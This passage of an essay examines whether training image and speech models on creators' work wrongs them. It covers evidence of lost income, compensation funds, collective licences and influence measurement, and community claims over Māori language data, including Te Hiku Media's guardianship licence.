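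The argument is also stronger against publishing weights than against training. A company that keeps a voice clone on its own servers can keep a promise to delete it on request. If every model had been kept this way, outsiders could not have run most of the tests of erasure described here. That is a good reason to allow publishing general models, where each person's contribution is small, but a poor reason to allow publishing clones of one person.

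If the company had told Irene before she signed that it would publish a copy of her voice and that nobody could recall it, she would have little ground for complaint in 2026, like someone who regrets publishing a candid memoir. If it told her only that it would use her recordings for training, she had no reason to think her decision was final.

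## Competition and pay

Irene wanted control of her voice, but many makers are mainly worried about money. An illustrator may complain that a developer paid her nothing for her drawings, that it paid too little, or that its model takes her customers even though she was paid. She can have more than one of these complaints, but they need different remedies. Any agreed fee ends the complaint about not being paid. Underpayment calls for a higher fee, which raises the question of what is fair. Losing customers is the hardest to put right, because a model can take them whether or not the developer paid for the training data.

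The objection about competition has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Image generators and speech synthesisers take paid work from the people whose work trained them.
2. Developers wrong people by using their work to build something that takes their paid work away.
3. So developers wrong these makers, even if they paid them.

### What has happened to makers' incomes

The best evidence for the first premise comes from one of the largest stock-picture sites, which began accepting AI-made pictures in December 2022. Sellers had to label them, and the site did not allow AI-made pictures of real brands, mainly because of copyright worries. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the brand pictures as a comparison group. They collected 3.3 million pictures under about 1,840 search terms, measured the change in sales for ordinary terms, such as "tennis ball", and subtracted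 the change for brand names, such as Starbucks. The site charges the same for every picture and pays the maker 33 percent, so fewer sales mean less income.

In newer estimates, *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28 percent and the number of people making them by 29 percent, while total sales rose by 82 percent. Buyers gained, and so did sellers of AI pictures. Because sales and sellers of pictures made without AI fell by about the same proportion, those who carried on without AI probably each sold about as much as before. Most of the loss would then have fallen on people who gave up or switched to AI.

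The researchers could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not how often. If some photographers moved into brand pictures, the measured loss would also be too large. The study measures the effect of competition rather than training, since pictures from a generator trained entirely on licensed work would have competed with the photographers in the same way.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examines a Chinese platform where illustrators sell commissioned art, after an advanced image model leaked. Orders and total revenue rose, and the average price fell. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders, so the lower average does not show that the same drawing became cheaper. Established artists kept most of the market.

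Early studies of online freelancers gave mixed results. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found little effect on image jobs after the first public image generator appeared. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers a study by Xiang Hui and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT's release, freelance writers got 2 percent fewer jobs per month and earned 5 percent less. They found similar effects for image work after the release of DALL·E 2 and Midjourney. These models were much weaker than today's.

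*Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) found no clear short-term fall in earnings among American artists. It compared artistic occupations that language models could affect a lot with those they could affect little, so it is a poor guide to illustrators, whose main competitor is an image generator. American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, according to an analysis of official statistics described in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). That total includes broadcasting, publishing and film, which had other troubles in the same period, so it doesn't show how many jobs were lost to AI.

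Surveys reach people who sell outside the platforms, but they rely on respondents' own judgment of what AI cost them. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) mostly checked portfolios or similar evidence that respondents were professionals. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers. The American voice actors' association NAVA explains its survey method in *The State of Voiceover* (2026), and BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026) gives the survey's main results. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports the newspaper Nikkei's survey of Japanese illustrators and designers. A British voice agency published its subscribers' answers in *State of the Industry Report 2025*.

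| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe | 54% said AI had reduced their income; 43% were neutral |
| Association of Photographers | About 600 of 3,000 members | 58% had lost work to AI; respondents' income rose 10% in a year |
| NAVA | 1,379 voice actors and others in the trade | 21% had lost work to AI in the past year, up from 14% the year before |
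| Nikkei | About 300 visual creators | 22% said AI had reduced their income in the past year |
| British voice agency | Subscribers, number not given | 65% had lower income, for any reason; 25% had higher |

None of these samples is random, and people who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer, a problem Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Losing commissions is only loosely related to losing income, since the photographers' income rose overall. ZURB's *The 21 Who Feel Paid and What They Have in Common* warns that a survey of illustrators cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a slow year. NAVA's rise from 14 to 21 percent is probably more informative, because a bias that stays the same from year to year would not produce it.

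Forecasts are often much larger. Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks Animation, predicted in 2023 that AI might soon replace up to 90 percent of jobs in animation. In 2024 CISAC, the international federation of collecting societies, forecast that AI would put 24 percent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. These are predictions and do not show that anyone has lost work.

The first premise is therefore true of stock pictures and probably of voice-overs. Many artists report losses in commissioned illustration, but nobody has measured them well.

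### A hypothetical fund for LAION-5B

Suppose, hypothetically, that developers put $100 million into a fund for everyone whose picture appears in LAION-5B, and paid the same amount for each image:

$100,000,000 ÷ 5,850,000,000 ≈ $0.017

That is about 1.7 cents an image, so a photographer with 5,000 images in the dataset would get about $85. Anthropic's settlement with book authors came to roughly $3,000 a book, or around 180,000 times as much per item. The gap is that large because the settlement was 15 times the size of the fund and covered about 12,000 times fewer works.

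American copyright law explains why so few works shared so much money. The authors had a strong claim over the pirated copies, though not over the training. An owner who registered a work in time can claim at least $750 for it without proving a loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The settlement covered only registered books. Few photographers register the pictures on their websites, so most could claim only the losses they could prove. Anthropic paid the $3,000 per book to avoid a trial over piracy, and the figure doesn't measure what a book adds to a model.

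A photograph usually takes less work than a book, but 5,000 photographs may represent a whole career. Even if the fund had been as large as Anthropic's settlement, the photographer would have received only about $1,280 for them. Sending 1.7 cents to someone with a single picture in the dataset would cost more than the payment itself. The fund would technically answer the complaint about not being paid, but few photographers would consider the matter settled.

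### Funds, collective licences and levies

Stock agencies run contributor funds, which are easier to operate because the agencies already know who their contributors are. Kaptur's *A Market on the Brink* puts Shutterstock's revenue from licensing content to AI companies at $104 million for one year, almost exactly the size of the hypothetical fund. At the average share of 20 percent, contributors would receive about $21 million. Adobe pays a bonus at its own discretion, so its contributors have nothing to bargain over.

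Under a collective licence, a society representing many makers sells one permission and divides the fee. Stim, the Swedish music rights society, launched one for AI in September 2025. Developers pay for training on its members' music and must use software that traces outputs back to the songs that influenced them. In late 2024, Spain's culture ministry proposed letting such societies also license works by non-members who did not object. It withdrew the plan within months after creators protested. In December 2025 a committee of the Indian government proposed a compulsory licence, under which developers would pay a share of their revenue and makers could not refuse.

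A levy is a charge that doesn't depend on whose work was copied. Germany introduced one on tape recorders in 1965 to compensate authors for home copying, and collecting societies distribute the money. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, proposed in 2023 that providers of generative AI should pay a levy where its output can replace human work, and that collecting societies should pass the proceeds on to authors.

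Collective licences are the most promising answer to underpayment, because a large society has the bargaining power to get higher fees and a single photographer does not. A levy suits the complaint about lost customers better, because it can help an illustrator whose drawings were never in the training data. Neither scheme requires makers' consent to training, and a compulsory licence or a levy that replaced the right to refuse would take away some of the control they have now. Many makers care about that control, and in the Association of Photographers' survey, almost 90 percent said they did not want to license their pictures for machine learning at all.

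### Can anyone measure influence?

Some companies pay creators according to how much their work influences what customers generate. This is easy for cloned voices because the customer chooses the voice, so nobody has to work out whose it was. ElevenLabs, a speech company, lets people add a clone of their own voice to a public library and pays them when customers use it.

For an image generator trained on millions of pictures, researchers usually define influence by imagining a second model trained without one of them. If θ stands for the model's weights, θ₋ᵢ for the weights after training without picture i, and L for the error when the model reconstructs an output x, the influence of picture i on x is

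L(x; θ₋ᵢ) − L(x; θ)

The result is positive if leaving out the picture makes the model worse at producing x. Calculating it exactly for every picture in LAION-5B would mean training 5.85 billion more models, so researchers estimate it. One common method compares the weight changes that training on the picture and training on x would each produce, and treats the picture as influential if the two changes point in a similar direction.

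In 2024, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues tested estimates of how much each training picture influences a given output, using a model trained on roughly 100,000 pictures. They removed the pictures that their method ranked highest for an output and retrained the model. This harmed the model's ability to produce that output much more than removing random pictures did. A group led by Xiaosen Zheng found that some formulas with no theoretical justification predicted influence better than the ones theory recommends. That makes such estimates a weak basis for deciding what to pay people, and retraining tests are too expensive to run routinely on commercial models. Bria, an Israeli company that trains image generators on licensed pictures, already pays its suppliers according to its own attribution software.

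A better estimate would not solve the problem of similar pictures. Suppose that only Maja and Tom have photographed a remote lighthouse, and that a generator can learn to draw it from either photograph. That ability is worth $100 to the developer. The developer loses nothing by leaving out just one picture, because it still has the other, so by the definition above neither picture has any influence. But it would lose the $100 if it left out both.

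The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what a picture adds over every possible order of arrival. Maja's picture comes first half the time and adds $100, and comes second the other half and adds nothing, so she and Tom each get $50. If a thousand people had taken equally good photographs of the lighthouse, each would get 10 cents. An exact calculation for n pictures needs the value of 2ⁿ possible training sets, so developers could only estimate the Shapley value by sampling.

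Developers can therefore measure influence reliably for a voice that customers select, and roughly for groups of pictures in small models. For a single photograph in a web-scale dataset, they would have to choose a formula, and that choice determines who gets paid. None of the formulas measures lost income, because a photographer can lose all her customers to a generator that her pictures did not influence.

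### Learning, competition and theft

Five British creators' organisations call generative AI "the greatest act of theft in modern history", PetaPixel reports. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, defends a more careful version of this charge. Developers did not deprive artists of their original pictures, as museum robbers would, and models copy particular pictures too seldom for plagiarism to be the main complaint. What developers took, Goetze argues, was labour:

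1. People own their labour, so they own what they make with it.
2. Someone who uses another person's work without permission to build a product steals that person's labour.
3. Developers built image generators from artists' work without permission.
4. So developers stole the artists' labour.

The first premise comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Goetze compares training to baking a cake with stolen grain. But human artists also learn from one another's work without asking, so the second premise, as it stands, would make most art theft.

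Goetze replies that artists share their work expecting other people to learn from it, and never accepted mass collection for training. Generators also work at a speed and scale that no human artist can match. They take opportunities from artists who are often badly paid already, while large technology companies profit. Goetze thinks this unfairness would persist even if developers paid royalties.

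These replies support different complaints. The point about artists' expectations concerns permission, so a licence the artists agreed to would answer it. The point about scale would still apply under a licence, but it has little to do with theft. The CommonCanvas generators learned from openly licensed photographs, and a commercial model built the same way could take just as much work from illustrators. Goetze says in a footnote that a different type of generator, trained on a small collection of permitted or public-domain works, would avoid the ethical faults. That is hard to reconcile with the claim about royalties, unless such a generator could never compete with artists.

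Critics answer that competition is not a wrong. Weavers lost their living to power looms, they argue, and illustrators do not deserve more protection than weavers just because copyright covers what they make. *ARTificial*, in the Yale Law Journal, likewise argues that copyright is the wrong tool for the ethical problems of generative AI. The critics' reply works well against the charge of theft but less well against the complaint about fairness, because the weavers may have had a just complaint too.

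Other philosophers look for a difference between human and machine learning that does not depend on scale. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) discusses James McIntyre's argument that, if artists had a very broad right to control what others learn from their work, a person's freedom of thought would usually outweigh it. The right would still restrict AI training, because a program has no such freedom. McIntyre doubts that artists have so broad a right. Bozenhard proposes instead that human artists can answer for how they use other people's work, and accept praise or blame for it, while an AI model cannot.

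That is a difference, but it does not show that training is wrong. The people who chose the training data can be held responsible for it, even if the model can't. Bozenhard responds that responsibility might then be spread over too many people, but that is true of most large companies' products. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right would follow from the idea.

"Exploitation" fits a complaint about low pay better than "theft" does. Someone can agree to a deal, gain from it and still be exploited, if the other party takes unfair advantage of their weak position. Wertheimer judged whether a price was fair by what a competitive market would set. By that standard, 1.7 cents for an ordinary photograph may be fair, because a buyer could use thousands of others instead.

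Under the standard, each photographer gets the price of the least valuable picture, however much all the pictures are worth together. Developers badly need the work that makers supply as a group, but they could do without almost any one maker's contribution. Makers as a group therefore have a much stronger claim to a larger share than any one photographer does, which is a good reason to prefer collective licences to millions of separate ones.

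### The model that nobody sold

Suppose a company trains an image generator on ten million drawings without permission, tests it for a week and never sells it or shows it to anyone. A second company licenses every drawing it uses from illustrators who understood the deal and were free to refuse. It sells its generator cheaply, and within two years illustrators' fees have halved. Which company acted worse?

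Suppose one company trains a model on people's drawings without asking. It may have infringed their copyright, but an illustrator who earns $40,000 a year loses no income. A second company breaks no promise and infringes no right, but its model cuts her income to $20,000. If she licensed her drawings to the second company, she has a fee to set against the loss, but refusing would not have protected her income.

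The licensed model is far worse for illustrators but better for their clients. Clients pay half as much, and some can afford illustrations for the first time. The growth in total sales on the stock-picture site suggests that this gain could be large. Whether the licensed model makes the world worse overall depends on how one weighs many small savings against a few ruined careers. The unlicensed model is worse only because it disrespects the makers' right to decide, and an apology and a modest payment would do much to repair that.

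The objection's second premise is therefore false as stated. A developer who pays a fair price to people who freely agreed does not wrong them by competing with them, any more than a former apprentice wrongs a master by opening a rival studio. But the harm is real even when nobody has done anything wrong, and no licence, opt-out or consent scheme prevents it. People who lose their living to a lawful competitor can still be owed help, though mainly by the rest of society.

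### When one maker says yes

One maker's consent also affects makers who refuse. Suppose ten narrators each earn $40,000 a year from a publisher, which offers a one-time payment of $60,000 for a voice clone good enough to read all its books. If all ten refuse, together they keep earning $400,000 a year. If one accepts, the other nine together lose $360,000 a year, and refusing no longer helps them. A narrator who trusts the others to refuse should refuse too, but one who expects somebody to accept does better by signing first.

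Nearly a third of the voice actors in NAVA's survey said that someone had asked them to license their voice for AI, often for a single fee. In the British agency's report, some subscribers blamed colleagues who chase quick AI income for eroding the trade. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, reports that actors also fear that even consensual cloning could devalue their work and shift bargaining power to studios.

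Lai and Zhang (2026), in *AI“偷”走我的声音* ("AI 'stole' my voice"), report that a platform offered Shen Anyu, a Chinese voice actor, a single payment for the AI rights to his voice. He was tempted, but his wife objected, and he decided that countless copies of his voice would leave him without work. His orders collapsed even though he refused. Copies of his voice had been appearing in online videos since 2023, and he is now suing a platform that offers a voice very like his.

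A narrator who accepts such an offer competes with her colleagues, as she would by reading for a lower fee, and does not wrong them. But she cannot consent on their behalf, and a developer who cites a hundred willing narrators has not answered the objections of those who lost work.

Photographers who refuse have even less influence over the result, because a developer needs many pictures but rarely needs any particular person's. In the Association of Photographers' survey, about 10 percent of respondents did not rule out licensing their pictures for machine learning. If the same share held among a million photographers with 5,000 pictures each, that tenth could supply 500 million pictures, seven times as many as the CommonCanvas team collected.

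Makers can regain some power by refusing together, but many are freelancers. In the United States, freelancers who agree among themselves on a minimum fee risk breaking competition law, which exempts unions of employees. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines allow some self-employed people to bargain collectively. Only 12 percent of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed belonged to a labour organisation, and 57 percent said AI had weakened their own bargaining position.

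Even a union of all illustrators could not stop a developer from training on out-of-copyright pictures. Joint bargaining can raise the price of new work, but it cannot bring back customers who are content with AI-generated images. Illustrators who lose customers this way need income that doesn't depend on whose pictures trained the model. It could come from a levy or from public support such as Ireland's basic income pilot, which was unrelated to AI and paid 2,000 artists €325 a week from 2022.

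## Claims made on behalf of a community

Some communities hold that a language, a tradition or the images of their ancestors belong to the whole group, so one member's consent is not enough. This differs from narrators refusing together, because each narrator is still protecting their own income. A traditional Māori facial tattoo, for example, records the wearer's descent. The wearer can agree to appear in an image generator's training data, but the cousins who share those ancestors have not agreed to have the pattern appear on invented faces.

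For a language, the argument runs:

1. A language belongs to the community that passed it down.
2. Outsiders need the community's permission to use what belongs to it, and no individual member can give that permission.
3. Training a speech model on recordings of a language uses the language.
4. The community did not give permission, even if every person recorded did.
5. So the developer lacked a permission it needed.

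### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media is a non-profit radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, that belongs to five Māori tribes. From 1867 the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and schools punished pupils who spoke Māori, beating some of them. After many families moved to the cities, the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90 to 12 percent within a generation, according to Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022).

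In 2016 the station's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties and show learners a transcript beside each interview. Few people knew Māori well enough to transcribe the interviews, and training a speech recogniser to do it required hours of transcribed speech. Many learners who could not transcribe an elder could read a sentence aloud, so Jones and his colleagues Keoni Mahelona and Suzanne Duncan prepared sentences that covered the sounds of the language and asked people to record them.

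The station offered $5,000 to the community group that sent in the most recordings, and invited dance troupes and canoe-racing teams to compete. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. One educator, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. The first speech recogniser trained on the recordings was 86 percent accurate. Komene said people trusted the station because it had promised to act as guardian of the recordings and told them "you still own your audio".

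According to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, an American translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for recordings soon after the station launched its recording app, and Te Hiku's team saw the request as "indigenous data theft". Jones said companies would use the data to "sell it back to us as a service", and Mahelona compared this to the taking of Māori land. The station had already kept its archive off YouTube and Facebook because uploading it would have given the platforms wide rights over it.

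The comparison with land explains the distrust, but it is weaker grounds for a claim against a translation company, which did not confiscate land or run the schools. Those wrongs give Māori a claim against the New Zealand state. They also made recordings of fluent speakers scarce, which is why companies ask for them.

### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku offers its recordings and tools under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. The station cares for the recordings and does not claim to own them. Its article *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) explains that any use must respect the people recorded, and any benefit must return to the source of the data. The station does not release the data openly and judges each request by Māori custom.

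Companies that want to connect their own software to Te Hiku Media's language tools must sign a binding agreement that rules out surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech, according to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024). The station keeps more freedom for itself, since the licence for its pronunciation app says it may use users' recordings to improve its own models.

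Critics could object that Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser on open-source software from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, but does not share its own data on the same terms. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* answers that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open tools and data. Letting everyone use the recordings mainly helps those who already have engineers and computers. This is a good reason for a small community to keep its data closed, though it doesn't show that the language belongs to anyone.

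The licence is largely untested. By April 2022 no other organisation had used the version that covers the data, and there were doubts about whether a court would enforce it. As a contract, it also binds only the people who sign it.

### Whisper's Māori audio

OpenAI released the speech recogniser Whisper in September 2022. It had trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). The Māori audio was only 0.2 percent of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in their competition.

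In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected to Whisper on Te Hiku's behalf. Their main questions were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and who gave it the right to make and publish a model from that data (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI did not publish a list of the training recordings. In the Hugging Face thread *Māori language governance & removal*, a user asked for a version retrained without Māori, and the first reply pointed out that the request was on the English-only model's page.

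Whisper is a poor test of the collective claim because nobody has shown that the individual speakers agreed either. If OpenAI had bought licences from the broadcasters and obtained every speaker's consent, the objections about copying and consent would fail, leaving only the claim on behalf of the community. Mozilla's Common Voice project comes close to that situation.

### Common Voice and the limits of individual consent

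Volunteers read sentences aloud on the Common Voice website, and other volunteers check the recordings. Mozilla releases them under a public-domain dedication, as LibriVox does, but it tells contributors that they are helping to build speech technology. By December 2025 the collection held 38,932 hours in 289 languages, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025).

Individual consent is close to complete for Common Voice. According to Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Mozilla Common Voice Dataset*, contributors know the purpose and lose nothing by refusing, and children need a guardian's involvement. The remaining gaps are small. The public-domain dedication allows any use, so contributors don't agree to a particular product, and they cannot effectively withdraw.

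Suppose forty of a language's 2,000 speakers contribute fifty hours of recordings, and a company uses them to build an app that teaches the language. All forty come from one valley, so the app marks the pronunciation of the next valley as wrong. The other 1,960 speakers object that children will learn to avoid the way their own grandparents speak, and they have no complaint about copying, pay or the use of their voices. The forty volunteers could not consent to that harm on their behalf.

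Te Hiku's engineers ran into a similar problem. Many northern speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo* but keeps its spelling. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of the station's recogniser that turned some of these words into nonsense, such as *haka mua* for *whakamua* ("forward"). The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught it to write every "h" sound as "h". Although the new version made fewer errors overall, the station held it back because it answers to the five northern tribes. It released the model after adding more training material, including about 90 hours of volunteers' recordings with more regional speech.

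The example supports a weaker premise than ownership. Māori is an official language of New Zealand, and Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission, presented the 2026 language week as an event for the whole country (Tukaki, 2026, *Te Reo Māori Belongs to Aotearoa*). If the language were property, a novelist would need permission to write in it. Some advocates of Māori control do not speak of property either. In November 2026 the Māori technologist Amber Craig described data as a living treasure that people should steward, not own (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

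The argument works better if it starts from the premise that speakers of a small language share a stake in how it survives. Developers would then need to give the community a say only when a tool could seriously affect the language. Māori speakers would get a say over a popular Māori voice assistant, but not over one more hour of Māori in a model of a hundred languages. This claim is stronger than that of narrators who lose work when a colleague sells a voice clone, because the narrators had no right to keep their customers, whereas a language consists of the way its speakers use it.

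### What Mozilla has changed

Mozilla has moved some way towards Te Hiku's position. It began exploring a similar licence in 2021. It also reported that Common Voice contributors had long wanted to release collections on terms other than the public-domain dedication (Mozilla, *Exciting news!*). In response, it created a separate platform, Mozilla Data Collective, where people can share a dataset openly or write their own licence.

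Since October 2025, Mozilla has distributed Common Voice only through this platform, where developers must open an account and accept its terms (Mozilla Foundation). In May 2026 the platform became a separate organisation based in Britain. It introduced a "Request to Access" function, which gives uploaders more control over who gets their data, and said it would later add a way to pay them, according to a Mozilla Foundation press release (2026).

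Common Voice itself keeps its public-domain dedication, so a community that wants to set conditions has to upload its own collection. The new controls also don't affect earlier copies. The Hugging Face page for an older release, Mozilla Foundation's *common_voice_17_0*, no longer holds any recordings but still lists models trained on them.

### Who speaks for the group?

Someone has to give permission on a community's behalf, and Māori do not agree on who that is. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru argues that no one person or tribe owns the language, and neither do Māori as a whole. Taiuru praises Te Hiku's work but says the station had a conflict of interest when it opposed Lionbridge, a translation company, because the two were competing to digitise the language. Taiuru still cares about control, and told the New Straits Times in *AI sparks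 concern about data sovereignty* (2023) that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data would be "re-colonised".

Microsoft had already worked with another body, the Māori Language Commission, to add Māori to its translation service in 2019, according to LocReport's *Microsoft adds Māori to translator* (2019). If several bodies can each speak for a language, a developer can go to whichever one is likely to agree.

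This difficulty is smaller for particular recordings than for the language as a whole. The northern tribes gave Te Hiku permission to digitise its archive. Each entrant in its competition chose to make the station guardian of their recordings, so its claim over those recordings does not need a theory of collective rights. It has much less authority over Whisper's 1,381 hours, whose speakers may come from anywhere in the country.

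Some members also want the technology now. A blind Māori speaker may want a phone that reads Māori aloud and not care which company makes it. Jones told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it is up to Māori whether Siri speaks their language, but if Māori decide collectively, a majority could refuse on the blind speaker's behalf. Speakers of other small languages have chosen openness. A recent release of Common Voice added Abaza, from the Caucasus, and Khakas, from Siberia, to its scripted part (Mozilla's *Release live*).

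The premise that no individual member can give permission is too strong. A Māori speaker can agree to record her own voice for Apple without her community's approval, though she can't hand over interviews with other people's grandparents. Her community's stake gives a company a reason to consult the community, but does not cancel her consent.

### Does refusal leave a language behind?

For Māori, the evidence is against the objection that turning large companies away will leave a language without modern tools. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports a large government grant to the station in 2019. Leoni and colleagues report that by 2024 Te Hiku had increased its speech recogniser's training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours and cut the share of words the recogniser got wrong from 27 to 10 percent.

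A synthetic voice for a single Māori dialect needed far less. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) reports that Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and his student Kingsley Eng built it from under eight hours of good recordings, with a word error rate of 6.78 percent. They built it because overseas companies had taken Māori data "with no input from us", in Keegan's words. The voice can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, so users do not have to send anything to a company.

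Smaller communities may not be able to do the same. Māori make up about 17 percent of New Zealand's population, and their language resembles English in its alphabet and sounds, which makes English-based tools easier to adapt. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest, has around a dozen speakers, and a single word can express a whole English sentence. For the Makah, refusing a company's help could mean having no speech recognition. But communities with related languages can share data. A researcher in the Cook Islands started from Te Hiku's data and reached roughly 70 percent accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech.

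Even Te Hiku expects to need large companies eventually, because Apple and Google control what runs on most phones. The licence is meant to set the terms for working with them, so refusing now may lead to a better agreement later.

### The CARE principles

The best-known general statement of what such an agreement should contain is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and advocates, published in 2019. They respond to the FAIR principles, a scientific standard under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR concerns how easily people can share data, and CARE concerns the people the data come from:

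| Principle | What it asks | Applied to a speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data | The community gets the finished tool or a share of the revenue |
| Authority to control | They should govern how others use it | A body that the speakers accept can refuse or set conditions |
| Responsibility | Users should show how their work supports the people concerned | The developer reports what it built and funds local training |
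| Ethics | Their rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage | Speakers test the model for dialect faults before release |

The principles have no legal force of their own. They draw on the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not a binding treaty. Article 31 of the declaration recognises a right to control cultural heritage, including oral traditions. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights.

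A contract or a condition of funding can make a community's claims binding on particular people. For example, Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy and IP Agreement Template* requires Māori groups' written approval for access to their data and lets them withdraw it after misuse. Physical control of the data also helps. In June 2026 Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of a group of tribal leaders, was preparing a storage network where Māori organisations can keep data on Māori-run systems (Mathieson 2026, *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*).

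A community may have little legal control over recordings that are already public. The Library of Congress holds wax cylinder recordings of the Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, made in 1890. The speakers are dead, so they cannot give individual consent. The community has attached digital labels stating its conditions of use, but these are not a legally enforceable contract. The Passamaquoddy could sue a developer who ignored them only if another law, such as copyright, gave them a claim.
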